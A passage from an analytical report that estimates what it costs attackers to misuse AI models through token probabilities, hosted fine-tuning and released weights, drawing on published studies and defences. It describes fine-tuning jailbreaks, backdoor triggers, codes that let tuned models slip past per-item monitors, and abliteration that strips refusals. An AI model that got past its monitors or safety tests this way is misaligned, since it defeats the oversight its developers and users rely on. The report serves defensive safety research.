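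Labunets and colleagues reported their findings to Google in November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum size for training steps and required at least four examples to be processed at a time, so that each reported loss covers several inputs. OpenAI had introduced its own minimum step size around January 2025, although the team had not sent it a report. These limits also disadvantage honest customers, since small steps can make training more stable.

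### What providers show now, and what users lose

OpenAI's current guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells programmers not to request token probabilities unless they have turned off reasoning, which the model otherwise does before it answers. Programmers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, which therefore return no probabilities. The guide applies the same rule to temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Without control over temperature, a search with token bias would be harder too. OpenAI lists these restrictions under unsupported parameters and does not mention security.

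Information on other providers is older and may be out of date. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic's interface for Claude returned only text. According to Labunets and colleagues, Google's ordinary Gemini interface returned no probabilities, but its business platform, Vertex AI, gave an average for each of up to eight answers. They also named two smaller providers, Cohere and GooseAI, that returned the probability of every token in the vocabulary.

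When a service removes token probabilities, honest users mainly lose a cheap measure of confidence. A company that sorts customer complaints can use the probabilities to accept a label the model rates at 99% and send one rated at 55% to a person. A developer describes this kind of use in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. In another thread, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user who had lost the feature asks for some other way to score confidence. One alternative is to run the same item ten times and count the answers, which costs ten times as much. Outside researchers also lose evidence about models, since Finlayson and colleagues showed that complete probabilities can reveal certain unannounced changes to a model, or which model produced an output. If a service also removes token bias, programmers lose a way to restrict a model's output to a fixed set of words.

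### How much the attacker gains

Token probabilities probably add little to jailbreaks of models that rely on refusal training alone. On the four models where Zhang and colleagues could compare the methods, the text version needed at most 32.4 queries on average. At the 2 cents per query assumed in earlier examples, those queries cost 65 cents, which is the most that probabilities could have saved an attacker per success. The results of Nasr and colleagues also suggest a small gain. They broke 12 published defences, most of them with success rates above 90%, and generally recommend attacks that work on text over those that use gradients. Human attackers in a contest with more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario, presumably without seeing any probabilities.

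The missing result for Claude Sonnet 4 would be more informative. If each failed search used all 200 queries, the text version needed about 380 queries per success, which would cost $7.60. If half of those queries were flagged, at 20 cents per flag as in the previous section's illustration, the total would be about $46. Access to probabilities might have reduced that cost, or produced answers to some of the 60% of requests on which the text version failed. Nobody has published such a test on a leading model with its full safeguards, and it would be worth running one before a developer offers probabilities for such a model.

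Token probabilities help an attacker more when the goal is to get information about the model or its instructions. Nazir and colleagues used them to recover hidden prompts, such as the confidential instructions a company gives its chatbot. They recovered 51% of test prompts exactly from Llama 2 Chat, compared with 21% for an earlier method that used only the model's text. This is a good reason to limit access to probabilities, though the harm falls mostly on the companies whose prompts leak.

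Token probabilities come from the main model, so they don't show how close an exchange came to passing a separate classifier. A developer that relies on classifiers can therefore publish some token probabilities without exposing its strongest defence, as long as it keeps the classifiers' scores secret. In the previous section's illustration, an automated search lost $66,000 worth of accounts because it had only yes-or-no feedback from the classifier. If graded classifier scores cut the number of queries to a tenth, the accounts would cost $6,600, which a novice with $30,000 could afford.

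## Whether a hosted fine-tuning service can be protected

An attacker who can only send text has to get past the safeguards with every request, but one who can upload training examples can pay once to change the model, after which each request costs about as much as an ordinary one. Researchers have done this through a commercial service for as little as 10 cents. The company running the service can check a fine-tuning job before, during and after training, but the value of those checks depends on how many attackers they catch and how many honest customers they block.

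### One payment, then ordinary prices

The attacker in the earlier Best-of-N example paid 2 cents a try and spent about $4,340 to get answers to 85 of 100 requests. If the same attacker instead buys a tuning job for $50, and the tuned model answers every request on the first try, all 100 answers cost $52. Even the easier requests in that example cost up to $5 each, so the tuning job could save money after about ten answers. In the sum from the first section, the price of the job is part of the discovery cost D, and a, the number of attempts per success, falls close to one.

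A universal jailbreak is also cheap to reuse, but only until the company patches the main model, and that patch may not reach a privately tuned version. However, the attacker is vulnerable because the company holds the only copy of the tuned model. If the company deletes it after three answers, each answer has cost the attacker about $17.

### What researchers have paid

Soon after OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained it on ten openly harmful examples for less than 20 cents (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They then gave it 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible score rose from 1.8% to 88.8%, and using 100 examples raised it to 91.8%. OpenAI was already screening uploads, but its screen flagged none of the 100 examples, although GPT-4 gave every one of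 them the worst score.

Screening has since become stricter. In *No, of course I can!*, Kazdan, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that by early 2025 OpenAI's service blocked openly harmful training data. They used harmless-looking data instead, at about $85 a job, and reached an attack success rate of 57% on GPT-4o and 72% on Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI paid them a reward for reporting the attack.

The widest test of commercial services, by Murphy and colleagues in July 2025, covered five models from OpenAI, three from Google and one from Anthropic, though the team ran only some of the experiments on two of the nine. A fine-tuning job cost $50 on average and took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The team scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless to the attacker) to 1, based on both the quality of the answer and the model's willingness to give it. The strongest kind of attack consistently scored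 close to 1. The team also tested four of the OpenAI models on general knowledge, and only GPT-4.1 mini clearly did worse after the attack. On two small open models, training on as few as ten harmful examples almost eliminated refusals.

OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, which offered the Anthropic model, screened the uploads in these tests, but Google's Vertex AI did not. The newest models in the study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now well behind the frontier. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same project, said that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped the attacks it used on closed models, though not more sophisticated ones. The $50 is therefore the price of getting past a service that lacks an obvious defence.

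The price has since fallen much further. In April 2026, Yoon, Jeung and colleagues attacked the four OpenAI models that supported fine-tuning by direct preference optimization (*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs*). They uploaded ten harmless-looking examples, the fewest the service accepts, and tested each tuned model on 300 harmful instructions, with five answers to each.

| Study | Model | Price of the job | Success before | Success after |
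|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Under $0.20 | 1.8% | 88.8% |
| Kazdan and colleagues | GPT-4o | About $85 | 8.6% | 57% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4o | $1.70 | 12% | 59% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | $1.70 | 7% | 70% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | $0.30 | 10% | 55% |
| Yoon and colleagues | GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 | 6% | 82% |

The studies used different judges, so small differences between their success rates mean little. The prices are easier to compare. With the tuned GPT-4.1, a success takes 1.4 tries on average if the tries are independent. At 2 cents a try, 100 successful answers would cost about $4.55 including the fine-tuning job, or less than 5 cents each.

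These prices leave out the work of inventing the attack. An attacker can take the method from a published paper, but the company can read the same paper. Yoon and colleagues also tried an older attack that needs only ten harmless examples, and OpenAI blocked every such job on the GPT-4.1 models. A published attack may therefore no longer work when someone tries it.

Honest customers make screening harder because they can weaken a model's refusals by accident. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on a popular set of harmless instructions, the share of harmful instructions that got a worst-rated answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Yoon and colleagues applied their kind of training to a small open model for a purpose an ordinary business might have. It achieved that purpose but also raised the attack success rate from 11% to 87%. A company that reads only the training examples can't tell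 such a customer from an attacker.

### The limit on checking one item at a time

Many screening systems decide separately whether each training example, or each exchange with the tuned model, is harmful. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, call these checks pointwise and argue that they have a limit in principle. The argument assumes that the company allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a request to translate a threatening letter. It also assumes that the model's harmless answers vary, as they do when it can phrase the same verdict in several ways.

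If both conditions hold, an attacker can use the variation as a code. Two people might agree that a postcard of a beach means yes and one of a mountain means no, and a postal inspector who sees one card learns nothing about the message. The attacker's message is likewise in the correlation between questions and answers, which no single pair reveals. If an honest customer might have produced each item, a pointwise check, which examines items one at a time, will reject about half of the honest customer's items if it rejects half of the attacker's.

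Davies and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's service with multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright theft. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the held-out explosives questions correctly. The team then built its own two monitors, one to look for policy breaches and the other for anything suspicious. With both running, one version of the attack still got 96.7% of the answers and another got 82.0%. Two older attacks, which hide harmful content in an artificial code, fell to 34.4% and 16.4%.

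A provider could remove the first assumption by refusing to let tuned models process any harmful text. The attack still worked fairly well when the training data contained no harmful text, but the attacker had to ask the finished model the harmful questions. Such a rule wouldn't affect a business that tunes a model to sort invoices, but it would make a model tuned to moderate a forum unusable, so the provider would have to make exceptions for customers it has checked.

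The second assumption is harder to remove. Another model could reword every answer, which would break a code based on phrasing. But many questions have several correct answers, and a code based on which one is given would still work after rewording.

The attack is also slow, because a choice among four answers conveys only two bits. Davies and colleagues sketch, but did not test, a way for a model to give a longer answer one letter at a time. A 2,000-character text would then take 2,000 exchanges, which would cost $40 at 2 cents each and leave a long trail of similar requests. They designed the attack only to beat checks that treat each item separately, and they don't consider it the most practical one. A company can avoid that weakness by checking many items together, though the team also showed that a model can learn several code words for each answer, which makes the pattern harder to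 see.

### Judging the whole job

A company can judge a fine-tuning job as a whole by examining the complete dataset and the resulting model. The simplest test is to ask the tuned model a standard list of harmful questions. This would have exposed all four models in the 2026 attack, which answered more than half of such questions. The company can decline to serve a model that no longer refuses them, even if the training examples looked innocent and whatever the customer intended. An honest customer could add examples of refusals and try again. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, mixing 100 safety examples with 100 harmful ones cut the share of worst-rated answers from 91.8% to 23.0%.

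An attacker can get a fine-tuned model past a safety test that uses a standard list of harmful requests by adding a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a request contains a secret trigger. Qi and colleagues built a backdoor into GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model's answers received the worst harmfulness rating for 4.2% of harmful instructions without the trigger and 63.3% with it.

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used a language model with tools to inspect fine-tuning jobs. This auditor reads the training examples, guesses what the customer might be attempting, tests that guess on the model before and after tuning, and gives the job a risk score. They tried it on eight attacks and five harmless jobs, auditing each 20 times. The table shows the share of attack audits that caught the attack, at three limits on the false-alarm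 rate for harmless jobs.

| What the auditor used | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard list of harmful questions | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and its own questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits with data and questions, then a review | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

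The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it looks. Five harmless jobs were each audited 20 times, so a 1% false-alarm rate is one audit out of 100. A single verdict makes the difference between a detection rate of 6.2% and one of 56.2%. The review of ten audits is probably more dependable, because it does almost as well with no false alarms.

Even a 1% false alarm rate can be a burden. If one job in 1,000 is an attack, then among 100,000 jobs the auditor would catch 56 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 999 honest customers, or about 18 for each attack caught. A company could have staff review the flagged jobs, but this would add labor costs. The version of the audit that used only the training data and questions caught 20.3% of attacks and cost about $1. That is much less than the $120 Egler and colleagues paid for an average tuning job, but ten times the price of the cheapest job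 in the 2026 attack, so small jobs would need a minimum fee.

An attacker who faces a 56.2% risk of detection mostly risks losing accounts. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker needs 2.3 jobs on average and loses 1.3 accounts. At $1.70 a job and $10 an account, the total is about $17, too little to deter an attacker. If the company ties each tuning account to a verified business, replacing an account may cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, and the same auditor becomes a serious obstacle. The attempts also aren't fully independent, because a company that catches one job can look for others like it.

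Attackers may find data that an auditor can't understand. The auditor did worst on an attack whose examples contained no visible sign of their purpose. Auditing is also difficult because the effect of harmful data can depend on the harmless data around it, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 examples meant to teach it to answer in German whenever a certain name appeared. On their own, the examples had no effect. When the team added 100,000 clean examples, the model answered in German on 72% of prompts with the name and on none without it. They think the clean examples show the model that the behaviour goes with the name and not with the task.

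A company that tested the suspicious examples separately would have concluded they were harmless. The effect was weaker for harmful behaviour. In one experiment, the rate of misaligned answers under a particular instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The work used small models and did not attack a commercial service, but it is a good reason to test the model the customer will use rather than parts of the uploaded data.

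### Watching the tuned model in use

The company can also check requests when the customer uses the fine-tuned model. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) studies attacks that train a model to understand requests in a secret code. Ordinary moderation software, which reads the text, caught almost none of these requests. The paper's defence is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. It caught more than 99% of the requests on average across seven codes, and at least 96.8% in each of the three codes that were not in the probe's training data. This presumably works because the model has to decode a request before it can answer, so its internal activity reflects the meaning even when the text hides it.

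The probe needs little extra computation and rarely raised false alarms on harmless tasks. Youstra and colleagues tested it on only one open model, Llama 3.1 70B, and did not test it against attackers who knew about it. They also left open whether it would catch the attack by Davies and colleagues. It might, because the model still has to understand the harmful question. But an honest customer who uses the model to sort forum posts also sends it harmful text to understand, so the probe would have to distinguish that customer from an attacker.

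Other defences change how the company trains or runs the model. *Antibody* (2026) describes a training method that reduces the influence of harmful examples on the weights. Kazdan and colleagues had the original model write the opening words of each answer before the tuned model took over. On open models this cut the success of two earlier attacks by 71% on average, but the group's own attack still succeeded on 29% to 60% of requests. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after tuning, and found that a defence at one stage rarely stopped attacks from another.

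The strongest option is probably to run the classifiers described earlier on private models too. An attacker who had trained away the refusals would then still have to get past the classifiers, which took UK AISI months to break. None of the commercial attacks in the table faced classifiers that strong. FAR.AI's "evil twin" argument, which treats a tunable model as if it had no safeguards, therefore applies much better to a service that checks only uploads than to one that also guards the finished model. But tuning may also help an attacker evade the classifiers, since it can teach the model to answer in forms they don't recognise. Until someone tests a tuned model behind strong classifiers, a cautious company should assume that hosted fine-tuning is easier to misuse than text access, by an unknown amount.

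### What customers can still buy

OpenAI, whose models most of these studies attacked, is leaving this market in steps. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to newcomers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July, it stopped new jobs for organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and it will stop all new jobs on the platform on 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no reason for the closure. It has also scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026.

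Whatever the reason, the closure makes this kind of attack harder. Anyone who opens an account today can't run the 10-cent job, so a new attacker needs control of an account that was already active. From January, even that won't be enough to tune a model. An attacker who finished a job before the closure can keep using the tuned model, so OpenAI still has reason to test and monitor the tuned models it runs.

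When Murphy and colleagues ran their tests in 2025, Google offered paid fine-tuning of its Gemini models through Vertex AI, and Amazon did the same for Claude 3 Haiku through Bedrock. Either company may have changed its models or checks since. Google did tighten its training settings in April 2025, after researchers used the reported training loss to guide attacks.

Companies that tune open models for their customers can use most of the same defences, but with much less effect. They sell computing power and convenience, and a customer they turn away can download the same weights. For the open models in their study, Murphy and colleagues needed an average of 15 minutes per job on H100 graphics processors, which anyone can rent. Screening may stop people who lack the skill to run the training themselves. For everyone else, it adds about as much work as setting up a rented machine.

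## Whether released weights can be made costly to misuse

Once someone has downloaded a model, the only protection left is what the developer built into the weights. How much work this adds for an attacker depends on whether the model has the harmful ability but refuses to use it, or never learned it. Removing refusals can take minutes, while teaching a model a subject left out of its training data takes much more text and some understanding of the subject.

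### Removing refusals from a capable model

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that fine-tuning, which developers use to add refusals, rarely alters a model's underlying abilities. It mostly adds a thin "wrapper" around them, and a little more training can restore access to them.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how well 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters resist tampering. Five were versions of one Llama model that other researchers had hardened against it. Of the nine attacks, two trained the model on harmless data, as an ordinary user might, six trained it on harmful data, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge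 and reasoning, fell by no more than a tenth. An automated judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

Under its most damaging attack, every model scored above 0.74. Models of 7 to 8 billion parameters without added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no safer. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. FAR.AI's *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that the gap between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them often widens as models get larger.

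The limit on lost ability makes these results more believable. Without it, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful fell from 59% to 18% on the knowledge test, so its harmful answers would probably have been useless.

An attacker may not need to train the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tested two attacks that involve no training on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with and without two hardening methods, SEAM and TAR. Abliteration edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing, and prefilling supplies the start of the model's answer. Prefilling alone did little at this size. The table shows the share of harmful requests answered before and after abliteration.

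| Test set | Hardening | No attack | After abliteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | None | 13% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 26% |
| AdvBench | None | 5% | 97% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 62% |
| HarmBench | None | 7% | 97% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 33% |

Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version answered it. These rates are therefore a form of ASR@96, and false alarms by the automated judge could have inflated them. But an attack can succeed with far fewer versions. Against SEAM, five versions chosen using separate test requests answered between 69% and 95% of requests, and a single version answered 84% on AdvBench. The edits hardly reduced the models' general ability. One edited version of the unhardened model scored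 67% on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, down from 68% before the edit.

People with little technical skill can now do this too. In May 2026 the Financial Times used a free tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Irish Times reprint of the newspaper's article, reports that the altered model gave the lethal dose of a poison, which the original had refused to discuss. This shows that the refusals were gone, but it is weak evidence of marginal risk because toxicology handbooks list lethal doses. The tool's maker told the Financial Times that the safeguards on Google's Gemma 4 were removed 90 minutes after its release.

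In WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, the head of the AI safety company Alice says that such work once took a senior data scientist, but that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. That must refer to small models, since a cheap laptop can't hold a large one.

### Why a fixed test overstates resistance

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by how much training it takes to bring the harmful behaviour back, counted in steps or tokens. In one step, the training program processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once. If each batch holds 30,000 tokens, 10,000 steps come to 300 million tokens.

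How resistant a hardened model appears depends heavily on which attack the researcher tries. Suppose a model withstands 5,000 training steps under each of nine common settings of the training program but only 50 under a tenth. A researcher who tests one of the nine will report 5,000 steps. An attacker who tries all ten for 50 steps each will succeed after 500 steps at most.

Hossain and colleagues found a large difference of this kind. They adjusted a defence called Booster to resist a weak attack of at most 64 steps on data that was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. They then used a full-strength attack on three models, each protected by Booster or a version of TAR. The score was at least 0.82 every time, whether or not they had adjusted the defence. The weak test alone would have made Booster look like a near-complete solution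 for Qwen3-8B.

Steps are also a poor measure of cost. A step on a large model takes more computing than one on a small model, and neither steps nor tokens include the time spent finding data and settings. Abliteration involves no training, so its step count is zero. A developer can use a step count to measure how long a model resisted one form of training, but still has to work out what the cheapest successful attack would cost.

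### TAR's record in later tests

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) is one of the best-known attempts to build lasting refusals into open weights. During training, the developer repeatedly simulates a fine-tuning attack, measures how harmful the attacked model has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would do less damage. SEAM instead shapes the weights so that fine-tuning the model to give better harmful answers makes it worse at ordinary tasks.

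Papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. But when other teams test them, even the best fail after several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to use TAR, one such defence, as a comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, and because two earlier studies had found that it struggled against fine-tuning attacks and made the model less fluent and less capable.

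Hossain and colleagues found that TAR gave some benefit but greatly reduced the model's ability. In the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers released, the worst harmfulness score under attack was 0.76, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. But even before any attack, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended model scored 45%. Only 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format. A developer willing to give up that much ability could release a weaker model instead.

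When the team applied TAR to three models themselves, it lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. None of the seven defences they applied themselves withstood the full set of attacks.

TAR resisted abliteration better than SEAM, but it is hard to tell by how much because Kuo and colleagues give conflicting figures. On HarmBench, the success rate after the full search is 33% in one table and 77% in another. On BeaverTails, it is 26% in the main experiment and 83% in a later one on the same Llama model, perhaps because the team trained the defence differently. TAR again made the model much less capable, reducing its MMLU score from 68% to 47% before any attack.

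Kuo and colleagues also propose a defence that simulates abliteration during training, in roughly the way TAR simulates fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it lowered the success of abliteration on the Llama model from 99% to 67%, and the success of fine-tuning from about 77% to 43%. If retries were independent, an attacker who used fine-tuning would need an average of 2.3 tries per answer instead of 1.3. At the 2 cents a try assumed earlier, that adds 2 cents to the cost of an answer. The real effect could be larger, because some requests may never succeed however often they are retried. But an attacker on their own machine can try other attacks without anyone noticing.

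No hardening method in these two studies makes removing refusals expensive enough to affect a release decision. Both teams worked mostly with models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, and a company with a larger budget might do better. Until one does, developers should assume that anyone who wants a version of a released model without refusals will get one.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning about dangerous biology. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text on the subject and some without. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two words from a list of suspect terms. This removed about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase. A milder version passed the suspect documents from the final phase to a classifier, which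 restored many of the harmless ones. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as methods applied after training withstood. The filtered models showed no loss in unrelated abilities.

The computing power for such an attack is cheap, though. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token:

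6 × 6.9 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A high-end graphics processor doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about nine hours to do this, which would cost $26 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The same calculation gives about $11,000 for a model with 3 trillion parameters, or less if the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large ones do.

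Obtaining the text is a larger obstacle. Three hundred million tokens is about 2,000 books' worth, all on one narrow subject. An attacker might need less if they chose the best sources, but choosing them takes expertise, and so does checking whether the retrained model's answers are correct. A novice who wants the model because they lack that expertise would struggle to do either. By comparison, an attacker who removes a model's refusals can see at once whether the removal has worked.

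An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt instead of training the model on it. The filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge supplied this way, for example by a search tool. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped prevent this, but none of the defences the team tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. Filtering is therefore most effective against people who don't know what to look for. Anyone who already has the right papers, whether an attacker or an honest biologist, can still ask the model to explain them.

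The results may not hold for larger models. O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous material, and they trained their models only until the unfiltered one got about half of them right, compared with a quarter for guessing. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, or learn them from fewer examples. The UK AI Security Institute's results with protein models are another reason for caution, because filtering worked but fine-tuning sometimes undid it.

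Filtering may also reduce safety. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that a model without dangerous material in its training data might be "naive" and fail to recognise malicious use. A hosted model needs to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. The problem matters less for open weights, since an attacker can remove the refusals anyway.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

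Filtering is probably harder for hacking than for biological weapons, because fixing security flaws takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with nearly 3 trillion parameters. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company did not want the release to extend what freely available models could do. Moonshot tested the effect on its own set of tasks that require a model to exploit real software flaws.

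| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The version without cuts scored 57.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, K3, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as K3. If retries were independent, an attacker would need 1.23 tries per success on average, instead of 1.10. The loss would matter more if the tasks the model can no longer do are the most dangerous ones, but an overall score doesn't measure that.

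Moonshot started from an existing model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. The cuts presumably affected only this later stage, so whatever K3 learned about hacking in pretraining is still in the weights. K3's refusals were also weak. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, though its abilities were well below those of the leading closed models.

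Moonshot's own comparison shows that the right training adds the missing skill to this model. We don't know how much an outsider would have to spend to do the same, so we can't tell whether the cuts protect anyone. An attacker would need suitable practice tasks and a lot of hardware, but not dangerous documents, because a program can check whether an exploit works. Restoring this skill may therefore take less specialist knowledge than restoring knowledge of biology. Moonshot deserves some credit for measuring the cuts' effect and publishing the result, even though the effect was small.

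### OpenAI's attack on its own model

A developer can also tamper with a model before release to find out what an attacker could get from it. OpenAI did this with its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The biology training used tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web, while the cybersecurity training used hacking challenges.

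They then compared the trained model with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3. It may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

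This was close to what FAR.AI asks for, since OpenAI tested the model as if its safeguards had already failed. OpenAI had also removed dangerous material from the training data, so the test covered an attacker who tries to restore the missing abilities. Few attackers have a training team as good as OpenAI's, so the result is more reassuring than a test with ten harmful examples would have been.

However, the result applies to methods from August 2025, and attackers have had more than a year since then to improve on them. The comparison with other models also has a weakness, because the baseline moves as new models are released and a large risk can build up in small steps.

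Such a test can't make a dangerous model safer. If gpt-oss had reached the High level, OpenAI would have had to withhold the weights, remove more of the dangerous ability, or argue that hardening would stop enough attackers. The last argument would have been very weak, given the evidence from TAR and similar methods.

### The cost of running a very large model

The costs so far are for changing a model, but an attacker also has to run it. Storing each parameter in four bits, or half a byte, is a common way to save memory, though it slightly lowers quality. The table assumes processors with 80 GB of memory that rent for $3 an hour each.

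| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 3 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the weights | 4 GB | 35 GB | 1,500 GB |
| Processors needed | 1 | 1 | 24 |
| Rent per hour | $3 | $3 | $72 |
| Rent for 100 hours | $300 | $300 | $7,200 |

The weights of the largest model would fill the memory of 19 processors. Running it would more realistically take 24, because the model also needs working memory and servers often hold eight processors each. The smallest model would also run on a good laptop for the price of the electricity.

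Suppose an attacker spends $500 removing the refusals from the 3-trillion-parameter model and $7,200 running it for 100 hours. The removal is only about 6% of the $7,700 total. Doubling the cost of removal would add $500, while doubling the hardware needed, if a developer could find a way to do that, would add $7,200. The novice with $30,000 in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues could afford either increase. That novice would also have to set up the model across three servers, which may be harder than finding the money. The company that rents out the servers knows who is paying, although it usually doesn't see the requests.

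Hardware costs much less per request when many people share it. An attacker who sends 20 requests an hour pays $3.60 for each, but if a host can serve 10,000 requests an hour on the same machines, each costs less than a cent. Someone could therefore run an altered copy of a very large model and sell access cheaply. The customers would again have only text access, but the host would have no reason to refuse them or close their accounts. Customers would still have to trust a stranger with their requests, as buyers of false accounts do.

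The hardware that the largest open models require protects against misuse more than their refusals do. This protection is temporary, because computing gets cheaper and smaller models become as capable. It is weakest against companies and governments, which may already own the hardware.

### One removal and many downloads

Most attackers don't have to pay for the removal themselves, because they can download a model that someone else has altered. The tool that the Financial Times tested had produced more than 3,500 altered models by May 2026, and people had downloaded them 13 million times, its maker told the newspaper. That averages about 3,700 downloads per model, so even if each removal cost $500, the cost would be about 13 cents per download. One person can download several models, and a few popular ones probably account for most of the total.

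No patch can recall these copies, so people who download one pay little more than the cost of running it.

Hardening could still help if it made it unlikely that anyone would do the work and share the result. Suppose 300 people are able to remove a safeguard, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and publishing the altered model. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If hardening lowers each person's chance to 0.1%, the combined chance falls to 26%, or to 10% if only 100 people have the skill. Hardening can therefore protect everyone for a while, but only if it deters nearly everyone who could defeat it. Refusal training deters far too few people. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, listed more than 6,000 abliterated models when WNYC reported on them, compared with about 600 in 2024.

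Demand is probably lower for models with dangerous knowledge restored than for models with refusals removed. Many people want a model without refusals for fiction, security work or curiosity, and have no reason to hide it, but few of them want one that knows how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

### A test that would show hardening works

A convincing test would let outsiders choose their own attacks. A developer could train a model without any text on some obscure but harmless subject, so that nobody has to handle dangerous material, and publish the weights. It could then offer $100,000 to anyone who restores the missing knowledge using no more than, say, $20,000 of computing and three months of expert work, while the model keeps at least 90% of its other abilities. Contestants should be allowed to combine training, direct edits and supplied documents. The developer should check the result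 by having the model complete tasks in the subject, because a model can do well on multiple-choice questions without being able to use what it knows.

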